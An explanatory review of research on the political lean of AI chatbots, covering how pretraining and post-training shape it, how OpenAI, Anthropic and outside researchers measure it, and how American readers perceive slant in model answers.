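In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences. The base model sometimes took the right's side and sometimes the left's, continuing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments for and against. Tam also scored the models' internal activity with a detector trained on tweets by members of Congress, and the spread of scores was less than a quarter as wide after tuning. She built the detector from the tuned model, so the base model's scores are harder to interpret than its sentences.

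Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to pick a side. A quiz that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced answer, and the model's default choices may happen to be ones the quiz counts as left-wing. This probably explains some of the lean but not all, because Rozado also found a left lean in open-ended policy recommendations.

The example replies used in training seem to matter most. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tuned small Llama and Qwen models on two public collections of examples and checked the models' stances throughout. One collection, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant replies were neutral. Training on it raised a Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points. The other, Alpaca, consists of synthetic instructions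 and answers, of which 67% took a supportive stance. Training on Alpaca barely changed the same model's share of neutral replies but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both collections were designed to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, the stage where raters' politics should have an effect. They report that stances hardly moved, because the two replies in a pair usually differed in style and not in politics. That slightly understates the change, since one training method raised the share of supportive replies on climate change by 27 points, though the largest rise on abortion was 11 points. When the researchers wrote pairs that did differ politically, one common method shifted the models' stances a lot. Raters can therefore change a model's politics when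 the replies they compare differ politically, but in the public data those replies rarely do. Companies' private rating data may be different.

Some of what looks like the raters' taste may come from the base model. Companies usually build a reward model, the scoring system that guides training, from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma had different values even when the rating data was the same.

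Post-training also varies between developers. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) compared two assistants built from the same Llama base, one tuned by Meta and the other tuned with an open recipe called Tülu 3. Only the Tülu version became more likely to doubt a claim when the claim's author had a lower-status job. The effect was under one percentage point and did not involve political parties, but it shows that a bias can come from a particular recipe rather than from post-training in general.

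### Do models share their makers' politics?

If companies' own views shape their assistants, models from different companies should disagree in predictable ways. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated the writer's view of the person from "very negative" to "very positive". This method avoids asking models directly about their politics.

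Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians lower than American models answering in English did. Among American models, Google's Gemini rated figures associated with equality and minority groups more favorably, while xAI's Grok did so for those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

The title overstates these results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which is hard to explain by the companies' perceived politics. The same model also rated people differently in different languages. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes. In Rozado's ranking a few months later, Google's models included both the least biased chat model (a small version of Gemma) and some of the most biased (the Gemini 1.5 models).

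*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a cause by comparing models from seven companies before and after post-training. The models read about invented disputes between two countries and had to say which country had acted more justifiably. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Qwen changed most. Its base version was close to neutral, but its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to one.

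Six out of seven is suggestive, but coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. A test that accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.03). Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly ended up favoring China. The base version of the French model, Mistral, almost never answered in the required format, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have preferences that the study's questions did not reveal. The study also concerns loyalty to countries, and a company could easily pass on a national viewpoint without a view about taxes.

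### Does training for truth move a model left?

Fulay and colleagues tested the truthfulness explanation with reward models because these models give every statement a score that researchers can compare. During training, the model learns to score the true statement in a pair higher than the false one. In the usual method, a true statement that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being the better one, according to the model.

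They trained on four sets of facts:

- TruthfulQA, a mix of questions that tempt models into repeating falsehoods
- FEVER, claims about people, places and things from Wikipedia
- SciQ, science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and Gemini

The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, on each dataset, repeating the training five times per size. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

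Political material in the fact sets could have caused the lean, so the researchers searched for it. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change, and removed it before training. The wording could also have caused the lean, for instance if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often. To check, they trained a crude model that only counts short word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three sets, so wording may explain one of the four results.

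Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data, and all of them leaned left too. This weakens the case that the slant comes from training for truthfulness in particular. The paper leaves open whether training for some other goal would have had the same effect.

Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Khetan and Khetan quote a left-leaning one, that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. Many conservatives would agree with that, so a higher score for it isn't clear evidence of left-wing bias.

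Later research supports part of the result. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Exler and others in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. But the 2026 work on inherited values suggests a rival explanation, that Pythia already leaned left before its truth training. Pythia's pretraining text had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content of any bulk collection that Ceron and colleagues examined. However, the Pythia model they tested had weak and mixed views, and slightly favoured restricting migration. It is still unclear whether truth training or the base model caused the lean.

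### How much of the lean is accuracy?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that an honest model has to look left-wing. People on the far right reject the evidence on climate change and vaccines more often than others do. An assistant that reports this evidence correctly will therefore contradict the right more often, and a test that counts disagreements will record a lean. A company could remove that lean only by making the assistant less accurate.

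Hagendorff's argument that accuracy produces a left lean is clearly right for questions like whether humans are warming the planet, but it is harder to tell how much of the measured lean comes from such questions. He cites the study by Fulay and colleagues as support, but its topic results don't fit his argument well. Adding the study's overall effect to its adjustment for each topic shows that the truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions (0.23 points of reward) and much less on climate change (0.07). They leaned right on the death penalty (0.15) and very slightly right on taxation (0.03). If accuracy were the main cause, the left lean should be among the largest on climate change and among the smallest on unions. The ordinary reward models leaned furthest left on climate change, but they had learned from preferences rather than a set of facts.

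The lean also appears on questions that facts can't settle. In the role-plays by Khetan and Khetan, judges scored each reply from 0 to 20 on how strongly it showed each of ten political values. The eight models averaged 17.0 for egalitarianism, 7.1 for respect for tradition and 6.1 for deference to authority. No finding establishes how much weight tradition deserves. The judges' own lean may exaggerate the gap, but that lean would have to be very large to explain all of it. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested mostly favoured a bigger welfare state. Evidence about children's development could support free childcare, but how much taxpayers should spend on it would still be a value judgement.

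AlDahoul and Zaki cite a study by Renault and others in which deployed assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. The Republicans in the sample may have posted more false claims, or the assistants may have marked them down for their party. Researchers could test this by showing an assistant the same claim under different party labels, much as AlDahoul and Zaki did with jobs.

Another useful test would be to ask about facts that embarrass the left. An assistant that leans left only because it is accurate should report the high imprisonment rates of immigrants in countries such as Greece as readily as the low American ones. Economics has many such questions because research on a tax or a price control can favour either party. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* warns that users may take a model's answer about cause and effect as a summary of the evidence when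 it partly reflects a leaning from training.

### Does harmlessness belong to the left?

Hagendorff also argues from moral psychology, where research suggests that liberals care most about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. AI companies train models to avoid harm and discrimination, and Hagendorff says that none of them instruct a model to honour authority or tradition. On this view, training for these goals makes models lean left, even if nobody at the company thinks about political parties.

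This is plausible for subjects such as hate speech, but harm is a less left-wing idea than the argument implies. Opponents of abortion and supporters of long prison sentences are also trying to prevent harm. The claim about instructions is also out of date, because the character traits Anthropic published four months later include respect for traditional values and institutions.

A little experimental evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who trained a Llama model on public datasets including HH-RLHF, a set of replies that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on HH-RLHF barely changed the model's stance on abortion with any of three training methods. This result is from one dataset and a small model, and companies train much more heavily for harmlessness, so the explanation could still be right for ChatGPT or Claude.

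### How easily a company could change the lean

A left lean isn't technically inevitable. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) moved two small open models left or right using 2,300 to 11,000 examples and a single graphics processor. They took posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning parts of Reddit for the left, and used a larger model to discard posts with no clear politics. The larger model then wrote an instruction that each post could answer, along with cleaner replies for and against the chosen ideology. They trained only a small set of parameters added to each small model.

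The tuned models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass, an online quiz, and in GPT-4's scores of their replies. Training on raw posts without instructions worked much less well. The scoring was crude, since it relied on five questions, one of which was listed twice. The left-tuned version of Mistral called itself a libertarian when asked about its ideology.

PoliTune shows what a company could do, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it. It also didn't test whether tuning made the models less accurate, which is the effect Hagendorff predicts. Tuning may well have that effect, since *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which training on partisan text made models worse at detecting misinformation.

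Because the lean is so easy to change, companies that keep it are at least tolerating it, though that is different from asking for it. Outsiders can't test the difference properly, because they would need two copies of the same assistant, one trained with the company's political rules and one without. The closest thing to such a test compared Grok's answers with and without xAI's editorial instructions, which moved the answers to the right. This is the best evidence that deliberate policy changes an assistant's politics, and it comes from a company that was pushing its assistant to the right. Grok was also the only model that didn't lean clearly left in the 2026 role-plays.

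## How is political slant in the answers measured?

The companies' own tests find little political slant in their assistants, while most outside tests find that the models lean left. Both results can be right, because the tests put models in different situations. OpenAI and Anthropic check whether an assistant gives a balanced answer when it is free to do so. Many outside researchers make a model pick a side, often in a single word, and record its choice.

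### OpenAI's 500 prompts

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It took the topics from party platforms and from cultural arguments over subjects such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, and a mild one and an emotionally charged one from each side. In the neutral question about the Mexican border, the user asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." In the charged liberal question, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum.

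OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade each reply for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, and language that amplifies the user's view or dismisses it, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.

The grader then gives the reply a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI also wrote reference answers as examples of objective replies, and even those don't score zero. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing models under the same rubric, and it shouldn't be read as the share of answers that are biased.

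OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, an earlier reasoning model. It also reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, which would be roughly 0.075 if the comparison is with GPT-4o, or 0.097 if it is with o3.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and most of the bias appeared in replies to charged ones. It usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplified emotion. Charged liberal prompts also produced more bias than charged conservative prompts did. The models may agree more readily with liberal users, or the liberal prompts may be more provocative. OpenAI could find out by asking people from both parties to rate how heated each prompt is.

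OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people use ChatGPT for other things. In a million replies, fewer than 100 would be biased. If 1% of the replies (10,000) were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. If only 0.1% (1,000) were political, up to 10% of them could be. OpenAI didn't publish the political share, so outsiders can't tell which is closer.

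Checking real replies one at a time also misses unequal treatment, which only a side-by-side comparison of opposing requests can reveal.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic based its test on that comparison. The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories.

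Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures. The first is even-handedness. A pair of replies scores low on this if, for example, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points. The second is whether a reply acknowledges opposing views, and the third is whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
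| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No more than 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No more than 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* gave both Claude models 95%, but Anthropic's own page lists 95% for Opus 4.1 and 94% for Sonnet 4.5. The difference hardly matters, since each run of the test produces new replies and slightly different scores. Anthropic's correction to another figure mattered more, because it moved Sonnet 4.5 from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above both. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28% of replies, then raised the figure to 35% eleven days later.

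The models also differed in their system prompts, which can affect the scores. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their makers' prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate what ChatGPT users get, although Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

### How far the graders agree

Anthropic compared its grader, Sonnet 4.5, with two other models. Sonnet 4.5's grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of individual pairs and with Opus 4.1's on 94%. In a similar test with human graders, two people agreed only 85% of the time.

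Much of the agreement in these percentages could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The six models' average even-handedness score was about 90%. Assuming that pass rate, the two language models agreed clearly more often than expected by chance, but the people barely did. This comparison is rough because the human test may have had a different pass rate, but it suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what makes two political essays equally good.

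Anthropic reports in its appendix that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. The GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while the Claude grader failed such pairs. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as unequal treatment. Claude's stricter reading seems better, since a user who asked for an argument and got a platitude would feel poorly served.

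Some of the prompts pose a harder problem because they ask what research supports a position. When the research mostly favours one side, honest answers for the two sides will differ in strength of evidence, and the model could lose points under the rubric for reporting that difference.

### The 2026 scores

Anthropic now reports results from this test when it releases a model. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the requests, the lowest rate of the three, and acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Figures from different system cards aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed how it handled replies in unusual formats, which slightly shifted the older models' scores.

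Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. With the usual system prompt, the public version scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

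In October, Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports finding no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that run. The machine-run site tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 mirrored pairs of prompts of its own, and a judge model from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. That is encouraging but imprecise, since 34 passes out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. When the site repeated questions, it found stronger signs of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in the one Claude pair it retested.

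With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer say much about which Claude model is fairer.

### Quizzes and role-play

Political quizzes are the oldest kind of outside test. A researcher gives the model statements to agree or disagree with and adds up the answers. Quizzes are inexpensive and easy to repeat, so they are useful for tracking changes. Brookings gave quizzes to seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. However, a quiz measures slant relative to a political centre that its writer chose.

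PoliticsBench, by Khetan and Khetan, uses 20 role-plays to put models in more realistic conflicts. In one about gender and sport, the model plays a parent whose daughter, a team captain, thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to speak. Over four stages, the model reacts, weighs conflicting loyalties, states under a deadline what it will not compromise on, and explains what it gave up. Three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, score the political values in each reply and how firmly it commits to a position.

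Models took much firmer positions in the role-plays than when asked political questions directly, with average commitment rising from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the pressure hardly changed their political direction, which moved by an average of 0.6 points on the benchmark's 200-point scale between the first and last stages.

Seven of the eight models leaned left, with scores from 24.8 (Claude) to 38.6 (Llama). Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average isn't clearly different from zero. The judges gave a balanced reply 15.5, and subtracting that from each model's score would put Claude at 9, Llama at 23 and Grok at −23, clearly on the right. This correction is crude because it assumes that the judges make the same error everywhere on the scale, but it shows how much the size of the lean, and even Grok's side, depends on where the judges place the centre.

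### Comparing models with politicians, judges and voters

Another way to define the political centre is to compare models with real people. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models (31 in an earlier version) to make decisions that Americans had already made. Prompted to act as a legislator, a justice or a voter, the models voted on 1,221 bills that Congress has considered since 2007, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answered 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 voters.

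The researchers then placed models and people on the same scales. On the scale for Congress, members who usually vote alike sit close together. For the survey scale, the researchers used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that best separates respondents. The resulting scale runs from strong Democrats to strong Republicans.

The models' political position depended on the group they were compared with. On the main party dimension in Congress, they ranged across most of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. They agreed with Democratic-appointed and Republican-appointed justices at similar rates, partly because many cases end in near-unanimous decisions. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

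The survey is probably the best measure of the models' political lean, because its questions on abortion or healthcare make it obvious which side is conservative. A short description of a bill or court case often doesn't make this clear, so the models' votes scatter. When Aldahoul and colleagues removed the instruction to role-play, some models refused to answer as a language model, but most answers stayed the same, so role-playing doesn't explain the result.

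The models' political lean varied by subject. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. Overall, about half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

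Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as mixing strong positions from both sides, much like moderate voters, but their own survey figures only partly support this. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance, which equals 1 minus the square of the average. The variance is 1 for someone who splits their answers evenly and 0 for someone who always takes the same side. The models averaged 0.60, close to the strong partisans' average of 0.61 and below the median voter's 0.79, so on this measure they resemble strong partisans more than moderates. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to giving about 82% of answers on one side, and 0.79 corresponds to about 73%.

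The researchers also compared base and tuned versions of three models. The base versions were mostly near the centre, and all three tuned versions were close to the average strong Democrat. This is further evidence that post-training strengthens the lean when a model has to choose.

To see whether the lean appears in ordinary use, the researchers took about 1,000 political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five newer models. Three judge models labelled each reply liberal, conservative or neutral. The net lean is the liberal share minus the conservative share.

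| Model | Neutral | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 80.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.2% | 7.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 12.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 18.0 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.4% | 23.5 points |

Most replies were neutral, so the lean is much weaker in real conversations than in one-word answers. Grok's figure is low, but it gave more conservative replies than any other model, along with many liberal ones. The labels are not very reliable, because the judges agreed only modestly (κ = 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which made some of the models being compared, although the paper describes the judges' makers as separate.

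Even a perfect comparison with American voters would only locate a model in American politics. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study that gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish issues before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions and found that most models were usually near the middle. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The tasks were more open than a survey, so the contrast with the American results doesn't only reflect where each country's centre lies.

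### Fair to both sides, but leaning when forced to choose

Suppose one user asks an assistant for an essay in favor of raising the minimum wage, and another user asks for an essay against it. The assistant writes six good paragraphs for each, citing three studies and conceding one point to the other side each time, so it passes Anthropic's test. A researcher then asks, "Do you support or oppose raising the minimum wage? Answer in one word." It answers "Support". An assistant that behaves like this on every issue could score 100% on even-handedness and still land well to the left of most voters on a survey.

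Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a real but less extreme example. It was among the most conservative models in the voter comparison, but only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. In Anthropic's test, it scored within about a point of the company's other models from early 2026.

A single forced answer doesn't prove a hidden conviction. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" only to mean a pattern of answers, which can change with the prompt. But a forced answer matters whenever a task leaves no room for two sides, such as a request for a one-sentence verdict or a voting recommendation.

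### Whether the lean persuades anyone

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether talking to models moves people towards the models' measured positions. In a preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans considered a policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to a model for three minutes or to have no conversation. Some models were instructed to argue a side. Others were chosen because they leaned left or right on that topic, and were told only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. There was also a balanced model. Participants then said whether they supported the proposal.

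Models instructed to argue a side increased movement towards that side by 10.6 percentage points compared with natural conversations. Neither the natural conversations (−0.2 points) nor the balanced model had a detectable effect. For the natural conversations, the margin of error excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

This reverses a claim in the earlier version, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, which reported shifts of up to 5 points even when people were only looking for information. The newer paper still reports an average effect of 3.5 points across all conversations and compares it favourably with campaign advertising, but that effect comes entirely from the models told to argue.

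One reason may be that the measured lean hardly showed in natural conversations. Those conversations ended on the model's measured side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the models that argued. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about an assistant whose lean is visible in its replies. It also measured opinions immediately after one short chat, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of use.

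### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions through their APIs (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It required answers of no more than 30 words, written at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

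OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. For example, it endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer healthcare. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's side in 43% of answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the conservative network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

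OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room to give context.

The word limit affects the results. A critic reran the test on two of the models, removing the Post's conditions one by one, and used newer language models to grade the answers. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the left's side.

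| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though few Republicans would answer that way. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, so it scored better for presenting two sides, even though most people see only one side to this question.

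The Post's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT users normally read. It still helps show what a model leaves out when space is short, as in voice assistants and brief summaries. Gemini's answers show that thirty words are enough for two short arguments, but GPT-5.5 usually gave only one.

The lean also persisted in the rerun. Under the final set of conditions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81% of its answers, but the grader judged 67% of its answers at least slightly left of centre overall, based on factors such as framing and the final recommendation, compared with 16% of Claude's. Checking only whether both sides appear doesn't measure which side the model treats as stronger.

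### Can companies grade themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the questions, defined the faults and picked one of their own models as the grader. Each grader was also one of the models being tested. A company could easily design a test that suits its own product without intending to.

Anthropic's results show little sign of crude favouritism, since they put two competitors ahead of Claude. When GPT-5 graded the six models instead, its scores were broadly similar (r = 0.86 for even-handedness). Outsiders can inspect the method in the repository for Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* and rerun the test with the published prompts and grading instructions. OpenAI published its definitions, some example prompts and a simplified version of its instructions, which is enough to criticise its test but not to repeat it exactly.

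Using another company's model as the grader doesn't solve the problem if the graders share a lean. The three judges in PoliticsBench agreed closely, but they all placed the balanced reply at about the same point left of centre, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores were correct.

Training a model for what a test measures can also make the test less informative. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to train and to test its models, and Anthropic rewards Claude for traits that closely resemble what its graders look for. A rising score is real progress on requests like those in the test, but the model may have improved less on requests the company didn't think to include. Public prompts also make it easier to train for the test, even by accident.

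An outside group could reduce most of these problems by writing new pairs for each round, keeping them private until the models had answered, and using graders from both parties alongside language models. The 85% agreement between human graders suggests that the group would need to have several people grade each pair and publish how often they disagreed.

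## Do users see the answers as politically slanted?

American readers generally see the answers as slanted, usually to the left. Republicans see more slant than Democrats do, but many Democrats see it too, even when they don't know which model wrote the answer.

### How a pair of answers becomes a score

The largest study of readers' judgements is by political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They released it in May 2025, and Stanford Graduate School of Business' page *Andrew B. Hall* lists it as a working paper. They wanted ordinary readers, rather than a quiz or a grader model, to decide what counts as slanted. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports Hall's objection that quizzes don't resemble the way people use assistants.

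The study had four steps:

1. The researchers put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They asked respondents what else they would want to ask, and added some of those questions.
2. Each respondent compared two answers to the same question, with the models' names removed.
3. The respondent said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then said which way the bias ran.
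4. The researchers averaged the verdicts on each model. A negative score means a lean towards the Democrats, and a positive score means a lean towards the Republicans.

The question about direction matters because comparing two answers doesn't show whether either one is neutral. If both favour the Democrats, one still has to rank as less biased, and the ranking alone could make that answer look neutral or even conservative.

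In the United States, 10,007 people made 18 judgements each, for a total of 180,126. The simplest way to score these judgements is to count "favours Democrats" as −1, "not biased" as 0 and "favours Republicans" as +1, then take the average. If 35 of 100 judgements of a model are "favours Democrats", 47 are "not biased" and 18 are "favours Republicans", the model's score is (18 − 35) ÷ 100, or −0.17.

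A score of −0.17 could also come from 17 verdicts of bias toward the Democrats and 83 of no bias. Most readers would then see no bias, whereas in the earlier case they disagree a lot. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that the team also calculated the share of each model's answers that readers called biased, which helps distinguish such cases.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged the models to take sides. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one question: "Should the federal minimum wage be significantly increased or remain at its current level?" A question that offers two options sounds like a request to pick one, although the models could answer at any length and argue both sides, which left them much freer than a one-word test would.

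### Which models looked most slanted

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Readers saw its answers as left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Readers saw its answers as unslanted on 21 topics, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three. The researchers report that one widely used model, which they don't name in their summary, leaned left on 24 topics. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left.

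"Unslanted" here presumably means that any lean was too small to detect, so some of Gemini's 21 unslanted topics may have had a slight lean. If the judgements were spread evenly, each model received about 250 per topic. Under the simple scoring above, a topic score would then have to be about 0.08 from zero to be distinguishable from chance.

The same distinction explains why news reports of the study seem to conflict. Grimmer said that every model scored at least slightly left of zero, and some headlines reported this as a finding that all AI models are biased. But when the researchers combined each company's models, they couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's average from neutral. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times as strong as Google's, and xAI's came second.

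For example, readers saw an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty as left-leaning. It said that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and it didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's own account of the research, adds that readers scored an answer from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. The question is mostly about values, so an answer can look slanted without misstating a fact.

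Hall also reports a newer round of the survey, covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Readers again saw a noticeable left lean in all of them except Gemini, but they now saw Grok, rather than OpenAI's models, as the most left-leaning. This is surprising, because xAI had been pushing Grok to the right that summer. One possible explanation is that the researchers queried Grok without xAI's editorial instructions. The business version of Grok also lacks those instructions, and the New York Times found that it answered much like ChatGPT or Gemini.

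Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters. Meta's models were among those rated, but readers placed them left of centre, like most of the others. The Polarization Research Lab says in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* that the data can be downloaded, so other researchers can check the scores.

### Newer models and a different question

A study by Stray and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. They collected 200 Reddit questions, ranging from neutral to angry, on 20 issues and had 7,434 Americans rate the models' replies. Each participant first gave their own position on an issue, then read one reply without knowing which model wrote it and rated it on a five-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

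This method measures a lean indirectly. It checks whether people on one side of the issue approve of a reply more than people on the other, rather than asking which party the reply favours. The table shows average approval of each model's ordinary reply and of a version in which GPT-5.4 had to give each side one short paragraph.

| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
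|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph per side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals were more pleased than conservatives with four of the five models. OpenAI's model had the largest gap, and OpenAI also had the largest gap of any company in the original 2025 study. The gap of 0.12 is about half a step on the five-point scale, which is noticeable but not large. Gemini also leaned left here, although its scores were neutral in 2025. The model was newer and the questions were often more heated, so this doesn't necessarily mean Google's models have changed.

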